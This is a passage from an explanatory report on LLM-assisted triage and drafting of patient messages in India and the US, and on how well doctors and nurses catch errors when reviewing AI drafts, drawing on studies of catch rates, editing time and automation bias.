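At Noora Health, a non-profit in India, nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month over WhatsApp. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes how software picks out the emergencies for them. An LLM extracts symptoms and facts such as the stage of pregnancy from each message, using a vocabulary that clinicians wrote. The software then applies fixed rules, also written by clinicians, to determine whether these amount to an emergency. For example, burning urination in pregnancy is an emergency only if the woman also has a fever.

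Noora previously gave an LLM a list of danger signs and let it decide which messages were emergencies. On 427 real messages, that system recognised 57% of emergencies, while the new rule-based system recognised 81%. Most of the gain came from the rules. An LLM that was given the same rules and made the decision itself recognised 84%, and the difference from 81% could be chance. Noora accepted the slightly lower figure because clinicians can trace each of the rule-based system's mistakes to its cause and correct the rules themselves. For example, the system did not classify a message about a blood pressure of 167 as an emergency because the rule covered only women whom Noora had enrolled as high-risk.

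Noora's nurses still answer every question, so if the software misses a woman's emergency, she waits in the ordinary queue and does not get an automatic reply. That wait can be dangerous. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026), a study of models that sort hospital inboxes by urgency, warns that a message rated low could stay at the bottom of the inbox. A maximum wait would prevent this, though the 72 hours that some health systems allow is far too long for a missed emergency.

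In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested sorting tools on 2,000 real messages from US patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Three physicians judged that 165 messages described a hazard. The tools included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as well as older kinds of classifier. No tool or combination of tools was accurate enough to work without a clinician. Two arrangements caught at least 80% of hazards when clinicians reviewed the flagged messages. One was a screen set to flag anything suspicious, and the other relied on disagreement between tools.

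| Sorting system | Messages | Dangers missed | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATRI | 450, written for the test | 31 of 270 (11.5%) | 24 of 180 (13%) |
| Noora Health's rules | 427, from patients | 28 of 147 (19%) | 73 of 280 (26%) |
| Sensitive screen (Basu and colleagues) | 2,000, from patients | 24 of 165 (14.5%) | about 1,320 of 1,835 (72%) |
| Disagreement between tools (Basu and colleagues) | The same 2,000 | 10 of 165 (6%) | about 1,600 of 1,835 (87%) |

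Some of these counts are calculated from published rates. The systems also define danger differently, so the table does not rank them. For example, MATRI's experts want a pregnant woman whose baby is moving less to seek care the same day, while Noora's rules treat this as an emergency from the second trimester.

The American results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to save work. With the sensitive screen, clinicians would still read 729 of every 1,000 messages, and 12 of the 271 that the screen passed as safe would describe a hazard. That is about 4%, still half the 8% rate among all messages. With the disagreement rule, clinicians would read 878 of every 1,000, and a clinic with the staff to do that might as well read them all.

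### Letting a second model or a confidence score decide

The methods above select answers for checking mainly by what the patient wrote. A service can also have a second LLM judge the draft answer. In *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance*, Kaumenova, Chakraborty and colleagues tested this in 2025 on invented conversations about preparing for a colonoscopy. The best of four judges, DeepSeek-R1, caught 58% of the answers that human raters considered wrong, but 44% of the answers it flagged were fine.

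The researchers then replaced each flagged answer with advice to contact the clinic. For Mistral Large, the weakest of the models that wrote answers, the number of harmful answers fell from 33 to 11 out of 251. For OpenAI's o3, the strongest model that people rated, it fell only from 10 to 9 out of 231, because the judge failed to flag nearly all of the harmful answers. Most harmful errors involved omitting or misreading an instruction, such as failing to mention that the patient needs a driver. A newer judge may do better, so a hospital should test the judge on errors made by the hospital's own model.

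PROMPTS sends automatic replies only when the confidence score is above 75%. A score of 75% does not necessarily mean that three in four answers are right, so a service has to compare the scores with clinicians' verdicts on its own messages. It then has to count the wrong answers above the threshold, since nobody will check those before they are sent.

*Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026) suggests that asking a model to reconsider its uncertain decisions is not an adequate replacement for review by a person. An LLM decided which scientific papers belonged in medical reviews, then reconsidered the 22% of decisions that were uncertain and changed none of them. The study recommends sending uncertain cases to a person, which seems sound for answers to patients too, although the two tasks are quite different.

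### Auditing the answers nobody reads

All of these rules leave some answers unread, and only checking a sample of those answers can show how many are wrong. Complaints and ratings cannot replace that check. When ASHABot asked health workers to rate its answers, they rated 96% as helpful, but they had asked the questions because they did not know the answers, so they could have missed errors.

Corrections by busy staff are also an unreliable guide to the AI's errors. In live use, Noora's nurses marked 17.8% of the emergency flags as false alarms, while clinicians who carefully labelled the test messages disagreed with 38% of the flags on those messages. The two sets of messages may have differed, but the nurses may also have let doubtful flags stand. Jagga and colleagues call the nurses' corrections a noisy signal and plan to check them.

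A small audit can expose a bad screening rule. If 4% of unread messages contain a hazard, as with the sensitive screen in the American study, a clinician who reads 100 of them at random will almost certainly find at least one. Rare errors take much longer to find. As with live supervision of AMIE, 300 cases without a dangerous error would still be consistent with a rate of about 1%, which could mean 100 dangerous answers a day for a service that sends 10,000 automatically. The audit should therefore continue after launch, with extra samples from topics such as bleeding or newborn fever, where a mistake would do the most harm.

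### Nurses and helpdesk staff in place of doctors

PROMPTS and Noora Health rely mainly on nurses to handle individual questions, and ASHABot asks nurse-midwives. Nurses and nurse-midwives outnumber doctors and often know the questions well. But a reviewer with less training may miss errors or introduce new ones. One health worker believed women should take iron tablets at night after a meal, while ASHABot recommended taking them in the morning on an empty stomach. The health worker asked her nurse-midwife, who agreed with her rather than the bot. Ramjee and colleagues consider the bot's answer correct, so if the nurse-midwife had been reviewing it, she would probably have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

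The accuracy checks before ASHABot's launch suggest the same thing. The researchers asked doctors and nurse-midwives to answer 50 test questions independently, then used an LLM to compare the bot's answers with theirs. The bot scored 96% for accuracy against the nurse-midwives' answers and 88% against the doctors'. Nurse-midwives might therefore have objected to fewer of the bot's answers than doctors would. But the doctors may instead have written more detailed answers, which would leave more for the bot's answers to contradict.

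Majority voting helps only if reviewers make different mistakes. If each of three nurse-midwives has an 80% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If all three learned the same outdated rule, they will agree on the wrong answer and the vote won't correct it.

None of these studies compared nurses with doctors as reviewers of the same drafts, so a hospital that wants to move reviewing from doctors to nurses should run that comparison first. It can also have doctors check whatever the service will reuse. In ASHABot, doctors approve new entries for the knowledge base, and at Noora, clinicians write the rules while nurses answer the mothers. A doctor who spends ten minutes on a standard reply about headaches in pregnancy may improve the advice to thousands of women. The nurse who reads an individual message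 can then concentrate on whether that reply suits the patient, as long as the nurse can question the patient and reach a doctor when unsure.

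## How reviewers edit a draft

A doctor or nurse who finds a fault in a draft can correct the text directly, tell the LLM what to change, or write a new answer. In June and July 2025, Sharma and colleagues timed nine ophthalmologists at Sankara Eye Hospital in Hyderabad and Jaipur as they answered patients' questions in each of these ways. All nine did at least ten cataract operations a week.

### Where the time saving came from

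The doctors worked in groups of three to answer 144 common questions from an earlier chatbot deployment. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch. Another received a draft from OpenAI's GPT-4o and could edit it directly. The third also received a draft but could change it only by writing instructions, such as "remove the first sentence". GPT-4o then revised the draft, marking additions in green and deletions in red. The doctors swapped roles so that each produced 16 answers by each method, and together they produced 432.

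Two doctors from a different group then scored each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of harm. The researchers did not tell the doctors which method had produced each answer, but the doctors could often have guessed from its length.

| Measure | Writing from scratch | Editing the draft directly | Instructing GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time per answer, seconds | 52.0 | 27.9 | 46.4 |
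| Drafts the doctor changed | No draft | 34 of 144 (23.6%) | 51 of 144 (35.4%) |
| Mean time when the doctor changed the draft, seconds | No draft | 50.2 | 85.3 |
| Mean time when the doctor left it alone, seconds (calculated) | No draft | 21 | 25 |
| Mean length of the final answer, characters | 90 | 335 | 352 |
| Harmful ratings | 14 | 7 | 5 |

Direct editing nearly halved the average time, but only because the doctors left three-quarters of the drafts unchanged. Editing a draft directly took them about as long as writing an answer from scratch, and changing one by instruction took much longer. The comparison may be slightly biased against editing, because the drafts that needed changes could have been for harder questions, which would also have taken longer to answer from scratch.

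In direct editing, doctors spent about 21 seconds on a draft they left unchanged. These drafts were about 60 words long, so that was enough time to read the question and the draft once, but hardly enough to look anything up. The CataractBot doctor who estimated 15 to 20 seconds per question probably worked in much the same way.

Better drafts would therefore save less time than one might expect. If a newer model cut the share of drafts that need changes from 24% to 10%, and reading a draft and editing one took as long as before, the average time for direct editing would fall from 28 seconds to about 24, nearly all of it spent reading. The time instruction takes depends more on the quality of the drafts. If doctors had to change more than about 45% of them, instruction would be slower than writing the answers themselves.

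These were also general questions that a surgeon could answer without opening a chart. Portal replies often depend on the patient's record and took clinicians minutes, so the 24-second saving is not a reliable estimate for them.

On average, the raters scored answers that began as drafts better than written ones on all three measures. They also rated instructed answers as slightly less harmful than directly edited ones. The counts of harmful ratings are small, so chance could easily explain the gap between seven and five, or even between 14 and seven. Written answers averaged only about 15 words, which leaves little room for precautions. The raters did not score GPT-4o's unedited drafts, so the experiment doesn't show how much the doctors improved them.

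The doctors found changing a draft by instruction the least demanding method, mentally and physically, and writing the most demanding. One said that when writing she kept wondering whether she had forgotten something, especially for a question about the dos and don'ts of surgery. Yet instruction took the longest, so a hospital comparing products should not assume that the method rated least demanding is also the fastest. Cao and colleagues, for example, asked clinicians how much effort editing would take but did not time it.

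### What the doctors changed

Across both editing methods, Sharma and colleagues counted 63 deletions, 43 additions, 27 corrections and 9 rewordings. Many drafts needed more than one kind of change.

One patient asked whether the surgeon would put a needle in their eye, and GPT-4o's draft said no. A doctor who was editing the draft directly changed the answer to say that surgeons do use needles for some steps. Another doctor, who was giving GPT-4o instructions, told it to remove the first sentence. This removed the false statement, but the patient might still not have learned whether to expect a needle.

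Most deletions removed a sentence or two that the doctor considered unnecessary. One doctor cut a warning that medicines used during surgery might cause drowsiness. That makes the answer easier to read, but a patient who plans to drive home may need the warning. The doctors also removed nearly every closing line that told the patient to consult a doctor.

Many additions supplied local detail. One doctor added advice to avoid sunlight and dusty places after surgery. Others changed prices from dollars to rupees or replaced the name of an operation with the one used locally. The hospital could have prevented some of these edits by telling GPT-4o that the patients were in India, which its prompt had not mentioned. It might also have avoided the need to correct a draft that told patients to fast for six hours. A doctor pointed out that this suits general anaesthesia, while cataract patients usually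 have local anaesthesia and need to fast for only two hours.

Doctors rarely reworded drafts. When they did, they asked GPT-4o to turn a paragraph into bullet points, for example, or replaced a textbook phrase with something they would say to a patient.

Clinicians edit differently for different readers. The cataract surgeons removed hedging because they thought patients wanted a definite answer. One would simply answer a question about swimming with "no, not for the first month." *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* describes clinicians doing the opposite in AI-drafted medical notes, where they replaced definite statements about diagnoses and causes with qualified ones. The writing instructions a hospital gives an AI for drafting notes may therefore not suit messages to patients.

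Clinicians sometimes add to drafts rather than shorten them. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues describe a patient in Groningen who asked about sending a stool sample after a norovirus infection. The two-sentence draft included a relevant fact about the virus and advised waiting until three weeks had passed, but it gave no plan for this patient. In the reply, the clinician sympathised with the patient, advised waiting four weeks and explained what would happen if the result was high.

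*Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Poursoltan and colleagues of how long physicians spent editing these messages. Messages that interpreted clinical information took the longest to edit, but edits about scheduling were so frequent that they took the most time overall. A hospital might therefore save more time by connecting the drafting software to its appointment calendar than by improving the medical content of the drafts.

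### The doctor who left "1 week" in place

One doctor left a draft's advice of one week for hair washing unchanged, though he would have said two. He told the researchers that he had edited "only where there was strong disagreement". Editing a draft directly took about 29 seconds longer than leaving it alone, so a busy doctor has a reason to leave differences he can tolerate.

A few doctors also said they skipped small local corrections when a draft seemed good enough, so doctors agreed with GPT-4o less often than the 76% of drafts they left unchanged in direct editing would suggest. Another doctor worried that reading such drafts "can manipulate our thinking", though the study was too short to show whether any doctor's own advice changed.

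Some uniformity is useful. One surgeon pointed out that doctors give different dates for the first visit after surgery, and that a hospital would want them all to give the same one. But the surgeons should choose that date together. The one-week rule for washing hair came from GPT-4o and would have reached the patient because a doctor did not object strongly enough.

A hospital that uses edits to improve later drafts also has to separate errors from preferences. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) describes rules for doing this with summaries of hospital stays. The rules keep the LLM's wording where it means the same as the clinician's, and they keep many valid details that the clinician left out. Where the two conflict, the clinician's version replaces the LLM's. Under that rule, a surgeon's edit from one week to two would replace the LLM's version even if it was only that surgeon's preference.

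The review screen could instead let a doctor approve the answer and add a note that she would have said two weeks. This should take less time than rewriting it, and the hospital would learn from several such notes that its surgeons need to agree on a number.

### Editing by hand or by instruction

Direct editing suits small changes on a computer, but it is awkward when a new sentence has to match the style of the rest. Sharma and colleagues found informal phrasing or errors in punctuation or grammar in nine directly edited answers and in none of those edited through instructions. When doctors disagreed with most of a draft, they usually deleted it and started again.

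Editing by instructing GPT-4o is slow when a draft has several faults. Doctors changed 51 drafts this way, using 134 instructions in total and seven each on two of the drafts. GPT-4o also misapplied instructions on five known occasions. For example, it removed the second sentence of one draft when told to remove the third. The doctors corrected these errors by repeating the instruction more precisely or returning to an earlier version.

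The researchers had asked everyone to use a computer, but three doctors did one of their two sessions on a phone. All three preferred instruction on the phone, because placing a cursor and deleting long passages on a small screen was tedious. One said he rarely sits at a computer and would probably use his phone for this work in practice. A hospital whose doctors review drafts on their phones should time them before relying on the 27.9-second figure.

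Sharma and colleagues suggest letting doctors switch between methods within one answer, with voice input for instructions and a clear undo button. They also suggest letting doctors type a rough answer and have the LLM correct the grammar. They did not test this, but CataractBot already rewrites surgeons' rough corrections similarly.

### Choosing the features of a review screen

Doctors said that the green and red marks helped them notice when GPT-4o had misapplied an instruction. Every doctor who gave instructions had the marks, though they could hide them, so the experiment did not measure how many mistakes doctors would have missed without them. There is still a strong case for showing reviewers the revised text, because CataractBot's surgeons, who never see the merged answer, cannot catch this kind of mistake.

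Marks can also show what a draft leaves out. *CARE* (2026) tested software that flags important sentences missing from AI summaries of medical texts. Clinicians saw an average of 25 flags per review, about 18% of which matched the study's reference labels. The clinicians' own highlights had a similar match rate, at 15%. The study had only three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, and none of them scored the final summaries. A 60-word answer would presumably need far fewer flags, but a reviewer may soon start ignoring them if four in five are wrong.

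**Showing sources.** A reviewer can check a claim faster if its source is next to it. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* tested a screen with charts of the patient's measurements beside each section of the draft. Three physicians rated how easy it was to find information, on a scale where 5 meant the same as their usual practice. Their average rating was 5.08, so they noticed little difference. All 24 reports had the charts, so the study could not isolate their effect.

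A hospital also has to decide which passages to highlight. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered 16 questions alone and then saw a model's recommendation with the documents it cited. Software that was not given the model's answer highlighted sentences relevant to the question or to any of the possible answers. The physicians still sometimes relied on the model wrongly. But the method is worth copying, because highlighting only the passage that supports a ten-day wait would make the entry listing two weeks easy to miss.

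When the cataract surgeons edited a draft directly, they shortened it from an average of 356 characters to 264. AMIE's reviewers also made many edits to shorten its notes. Sharma and colleagues propose two-sentence drafts with an option to expand them. Shorter drafts could reduce reading time, which editing features cannot do, but the proposal is untested. Burdick, the physician on the Dartmouth study, says colleagues report saving about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He thinks a draft may take longer than writing from scratch if 75% of it needs editing, but both figures are impressions rather than measurements.

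A shorter draft may omit a warning, which is harder for a doctor to catch than an unnecessary sentence because she has to remember it herself. Before shortening its drafts, a hospital could have doctors score long and short versions of the same answers for missing warnings. It could then keep those warnings and cut the repetition.

CataractBot and the chronic disease screen let a doctor approve an answer with a single button. Neither study compared this with a slower form of approval. The button can save only a second or two, since the doctor still has to read the draft.

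To discourage careless approval, Sharma and colleagues suggest requiring doctors to justify their edits. This could encourage careless approval instead, because a doctor who must explain a change has another reason not to make it. Their other suggestion, periodic audits, does not have this problem. A hospital could also make common edits nearly as quick as approval. Of the 63 deletions in the experiment, 54 removed only one or two sentences, so a delete button beside each sentence would cover most of them. To change one week to two, a doctor could tap the number and choose another.

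## How many errors reviewers catch, and whether their edits help

A delete button beside each sentence helps only if the doctor notices which sentence is wrong. The catch rate is the share of wrong drafts that a reviewer notices and corrects. A service cannot measure it from its logs, because a draft with an overlooked error looks the same there as a good one. Researchers therefore plant errors in drafts and count how many the reviewers correct.

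### Four planted errors in 18 drafts

The closest test to checking real patient messages is a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*. PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, reports that 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites around Baltimore and Washington each received 18 patient messages with AI-generated drafts, which they could edit before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors.

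Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes four drafts with errors. One misspelt the name of a medicine, another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general information about stomach viruses when a child had the textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

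Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and the ketoacidosis error by 15. On average, the physicians missed about two-thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four.

For each error, 35% to 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent the faulty draft unchanged. Roughly another four to eight edited the draft but still sent the error, so hospitals can't treat an edit as proof of a careful check.

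In the survey afterwards, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% called them trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use. Only one physician had caught every error, so at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe had sent a patient a reply containing an error.

The patients were fictitious, so the physicians may have been less careful than usual because nobody could be harmed. They also had no memory of the patients to help them. But 22% of the drafts in this test contained errors, and a reviewer who sees one only every few days may be less alert. The catch rate is also imprecise. Twenty physicians and four errors give 80 chances to catch an error, so a standard 95% interval runs from about 23% to 44%. Four different errors might also have produced quite a different rate.

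The errors themselves were realistic. Two of the four concerned urgency, like most of the dangerous drafts in the Boston cancer study.

### Catching hallucinations and resisting bad advice

Junior clinicians did worse in a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026. They detected 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o during simulated encounters, according to the physician Ashoo (2026) in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*. Thirteen per cent of the clinicians detected none. Detection did not improve when the clinical stakes were higher, so a hospital cannot assume that reviewers miss only trivial errors.

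As in message review, the clinicians in this task read an LLM's text and had to spot what was false. But they were early in their careers, and they were judging medical information rather than a reply they were about to sign. The two teams used different errors, so the difference between 15.8% and a third may have little to do with seniority.

A randomised trial published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026 tested diagnostic reasoning, a task further from message review. In NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, Ashoo reports that 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant mistakes. The group with the error-prone suggestions scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning,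 compared with 90% for the control group.

About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the advice affected only those who consulted it, the gap between the groups would be about 20 points among them, compared with 14 among all the physicians.

The control group also had AI advice, but theirs was correct, so the 14-point difference combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. The trial had no group working without AI, so the two effects can't be separated. The physicians were also making their own diagnoses and could choose whether to seek a second opinion. Message reviewers don't have that choice, because the draft is already on their screen, though the questions they handle are usually much easier.

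### Why a doctor reads past an error

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on it from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they explained it as a problem of attention, with people especially likely to skip their own check when they have a lot else to think about. Most doctors are in that position when they clear an inbox between appointments.

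**Rare errors.** Fourteen of the 18 drafts in the Baltimore–Washington test were fine, and a physician who has read several good drafts in a row expects the next to be good too. Biro and colleagues suggest that this made the physicians less vigilant. If they are right, errors will be harder to catch as models improve and make fewer of them. But they did not vary the error rate, so this is still a hypothesis for patient messages.

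A false sentence from an LLM reads as smoothly as a true one, and references can make it more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 dermatology physicians gave their own answers before seeing those of CORA, a system that cites its sources. In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Physicians abandoned their right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a citation supported CORA's answer, and in 2 of the 25 where they saw no such support.

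The physicians rated the citations after reading the answer, so some may have found a citation convincing because the answer had already persuaded them. Even so, the result is a reason for caution when showing sources on any review screen.

People who start from a suggested figure tend to adjust it too little, an effect called anchoring. This may partly explain why the cataract surgeon left "1 week" in a draft when he would have said two weeks.

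The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of an AI. They corrected the AI's mistakes less often when doing so took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The task was not medical, but the result may help explain why doctors approved some of CataractBot's "I don't know" replies.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested the effect of time pressure on pathology experts estimating whether more than 25% of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), the experts abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice from an AI. This happened about as often with time pressure as without it, although their estimates were further from the truth under pressure. With only 38 such cases across the two conditions, the evidence is weak, but it suggests that more time alone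 may not make reviewers overrule the AI more often.

**Omissions.** Every sentence in the reply about stomach viruses could have been true, so to find the fault, a physician had to think of ketoacidosis herself from what the parent or child had written. The test gives little evidence that a missing warning is harder to catch than a false statement. Fifteen physicians missed the ketoacidosis, and at least 13 missed the misspelt medicine, which was on the page.

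### What researchers have tried

Training has not solved the problem. The physicians in the *NEJM AI* trial had taken 20 hours of training and still did worse with bad advice. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it does not support Ashoo's conclusion that the training made no difference. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do before they used a chatbot on a case. The students did not reliably recognize whether the chatbot's influence was helpful or harmful.

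Warning reviewers about AI errors is easy, but there is little evidence on whether it helps. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues reminded all 70 participating American physicians that the AI's output could contain errors or gaps. Among those who saw the AI's opinion after giving their own, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps still fell in 12 of 146 cases. Because every participant received the warning, the trial can't show whether it prevented other mistakes.

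Explanations of an AI's answer can make diagnoses less accurate. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. In another study that it cites, explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnosis on the screen, even though the explanations contained errors. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among 111 novice medical students, misleading explanations lowered accuracy and correct ones did not significantly raise it.

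Software could also highlight the parts of a draft that the model is uncertain about. Everett and colleagues recommend that future systems share well-calibrated confidence scores, so that statements scored at 90% are right 90% of the time, but they did not test this. Highlighting would direct reviewers to the right place if most errors fell in the highlighted text. But even the best AI judge in the colonoscopy study missed many wrong answers, and a reviewer who comes to rely on highlights may skim everything else. A hospital that tries highlighting should plant some errors in the unmarked text and check whether its reviewers catch fewer of them than they did without highlighting.

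In theory, the most promising remedy is for reviewers to commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's, but physicians in a study by Everett and colleagues did no better in that order. The study used a version of GPT-4 instructed to set out where it and the physician disagreed. Physicians who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's opinion, while those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. The three-point difference could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, seeing the AI's opinion first was better by about nine points, which chance is less likely to explain.

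This is the opposite of what we would expect if writing first were good protection. But the AI alone scored 87%, so physicians who anchored on its answer were usually anchoring on a correct one. The cases that matter to a service are those in which the draft is wrong, and the trial did not report them separately. The dermatology experiment did, but everyone in it answered before seeing CORA's answer. When CORA contradicted a right answer, physicians kept their own in 31 of 48 cases (65%). No group saw CORA's answer first, so the experiment cannot show whether answering first helped them do so.

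Everett and colleagues also found that physicians' diagnoses influenced the AI's. The AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48% of sampled cases when it was given them, and in 3% when it was not. A second opinion is much less useful if it copies the first, so a service that asks reviewers to answer first should keep their answers out of the AI's prompt.

Requiring reviewers to write a full answer to each patient message before seeing the draft would also remove all the time that drafts saved the cataract surgeons. A quicker version would hide the draft until the reviewer has read the message and judged its urgency with one tap, choosing "today", "this week" or "no visit needed". The software could then alert the reviewer if the draft gives different advice. None of these experiments tried this, but it would be easy to test with the ketoacidosis and blood clot messages.

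A hospital could also add a few drafts with known errors to the ordinary queue, with software that stops them from reaching patients. This would measure what share of errors its own reviewers catch on a normal working day, which no simulation can do. It might also keep reviewers alert, since errors would be less rare. The hospital should tell staff that it does this, and it should plant only a few drafts, because reviewers would spend time on them and, if the software failed, a patient would receive a deliberate error.

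### Whether review still improves a better model's answers

A reviewer can make an answer worse as well as better. Suppose a model is right with probability *p*. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers, which is the catch rate, and turns a share *h* of its right answers into wrong ones. After review, the share of right answers is

*p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)*c*

and this is higher than *p* only if (1 − *p*)*c* is larger than *ph*. With a catch rate of one third, a reviewer can spoil up to 14% of the right answers from a model that is right 70% of the time before review does more harm than good. If the model is right 90% of the time, the limit is 3.7%, and at 98% it is 0.7%. A better model leaves the reviewer fewer errors to fix and more right answers to damage.

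The paper on the dermatology experiment gives the numbers of physicians who were right or wrong before and after seeing CORA's answer, so we can calculate both shares.

| CORA's answer | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| Wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

CORA improved the physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But CORA's own answers were right in 87.5% of these cases, so the physicians would have done better to accept them all. Their final answer was right in 31 of the 92 cases that CORA got wrong (34%), and wrong in 67 of the 644 that it got right (10%). At those rates, review would improve accuracy only if CORA was right less than about 76% of the time.

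The 34% happens to be close to the catch rate for patient messages, but the 10% is probably too high for them because these physicians had already committed to an answer and some stuck to it. A reviewer who starts from the draft, as the cataract surgeons did, probably changes less. The calculation also counts every mistake equally. Catching one case of ketoacidosis outweighs making many answers slightly worse, so a service should count dangerous errors separately before deciding that review is not worthwhile.

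Other comparisons had similar results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. These percentages come from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Everett and colleagues, who designed their system partly in response to that result, narrowed the gap between physicians using AI and the AI alone, but their physicians still did no better than the AI. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI also did not outperform the AI alone. Physicians in these studies were solving cases, not approving messages. In AMIE's simulated consultations, physicians did edit and approve the AI's work, and raters thought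 the edits had worsened the diagnosis more often than they improved it.

AI has raised clinicians' performance in narrower tasks. In a Swedish breast screening trial that Sánchez describes, radiologists with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and their reading workload fell by 44%. This is good evidence for using AI in screening, but it does not show what the radiologist adds to the AI, because the trial had no group screened by AI alone.

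Newer systems have a larger lead over physicians on hard cases. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, which coordinates several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and make a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

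No physician in that comparison checked the system's diagnosis, so it does not measure what review adds, but it does show how hard review could become. A generalist who would solve about a third of such cases alone will often disagree with the system when it is right, and has no easy way to tell which disagreements matter. Specialists, who normally see these patients, might do better. The cases were simulated, with no patient outcomes. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that a hospital study is planned.

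Most patient messages are nothing like these cases. Any eye surgeon knows whether a patient may wash her hair, so a wrong draft on that kind of question is more likely to get through because the reviewer didn't read it closely than because she knew too little. The surgeon's knowledge is still useful as models improve, but she needs it on fewer drafts, which makes it harder for her to stay attentive.

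A reviewer's knowledge may also fade with disuse. Sánchez cites a study of doctors who had begun to use AI routinely in colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, they found adenomas (a type of growth) 22.4% of the time, down from 28.4% before. The study compared two periods, so something else may have changed between them. If reviewers who seldom write answers lose skill in the same way, the share of errors they catch in the first month would overstate the share they catch by the third year.

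### What the reviewer knows that the model does not

The main objection to this evidence is that test cases remove the reviewer's biggest advantage, which is information the model lacks. A physician in a clinic may have examined the patient last week, and she knows how her hospital works, but in a test she reads only the same few paragraphs as the model.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that evaluators found fabricated or clinically inaccurate content in 50 of 1,469 AI responses (3.4%) in African primary care. In one, the model read "FGC" in a clinical note as "female genital circumcision", when the clinician had meant "fair general condition". In another, it flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although the patient was in Nairobi, about 1,800 metres above sea level, where that reading is unremarkable. A local clinician would recognise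 both mistakes at once, but someone with more education who didn't know the setting might miss them.

Missing facts are also a problem in drafts for portal messages. The model in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* had access to a patient's list of medicines but not to the notes from clinic visits. If the notes record that a patient stopped a medicine last month because it made her dizzy, her doctor may remember this, but the model would not have that information.

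This is a good argument for review, but it does not explain why reviewers missed the planted errors. A physician could recognise outdated vaccine guidance or a misspelt medicine without knowing the patient, and the child's signs of ketoacidosis were in the message. Knowing the patient helps only if the reviewer stops to think about that patient or opens the chart. The cataract surgeons' quick readings left little time for that. When a nurse or an on-call doctor covers the inbox, the reviewer may never have met the patient.

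The advantage will also shrink as hospitals give the model more of the patient's record, as Colorado's did with the last clinic note. They can add local rules to the knowledge base too. The reviewer's remaining advantage will be knowing what nobody wrote down, such as how frail the patient looked or whether she tends to play down her pain.

A hospital could design its review to catch advice that is wrong for the particular patient. Doctors reviewing CataractBot's answers are asked only about accuracy and completeness, which encourages them to recheck the medical facts that a good model mostly gets right. The review screen could also include a question about whether anything about this patient changes the advice, and show the patient's recent operations, kidney function and current medicines next to the patient's question. To test this, the hospital would need to give doctors drafts written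 for patients they know and plant a different kind of error from those in the Baltimore–Washington test, such as recommending a painkiller that is safe for most people but not for a patient with failing kidneys.

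## Calculating the remaining errors, the delay and the staff time

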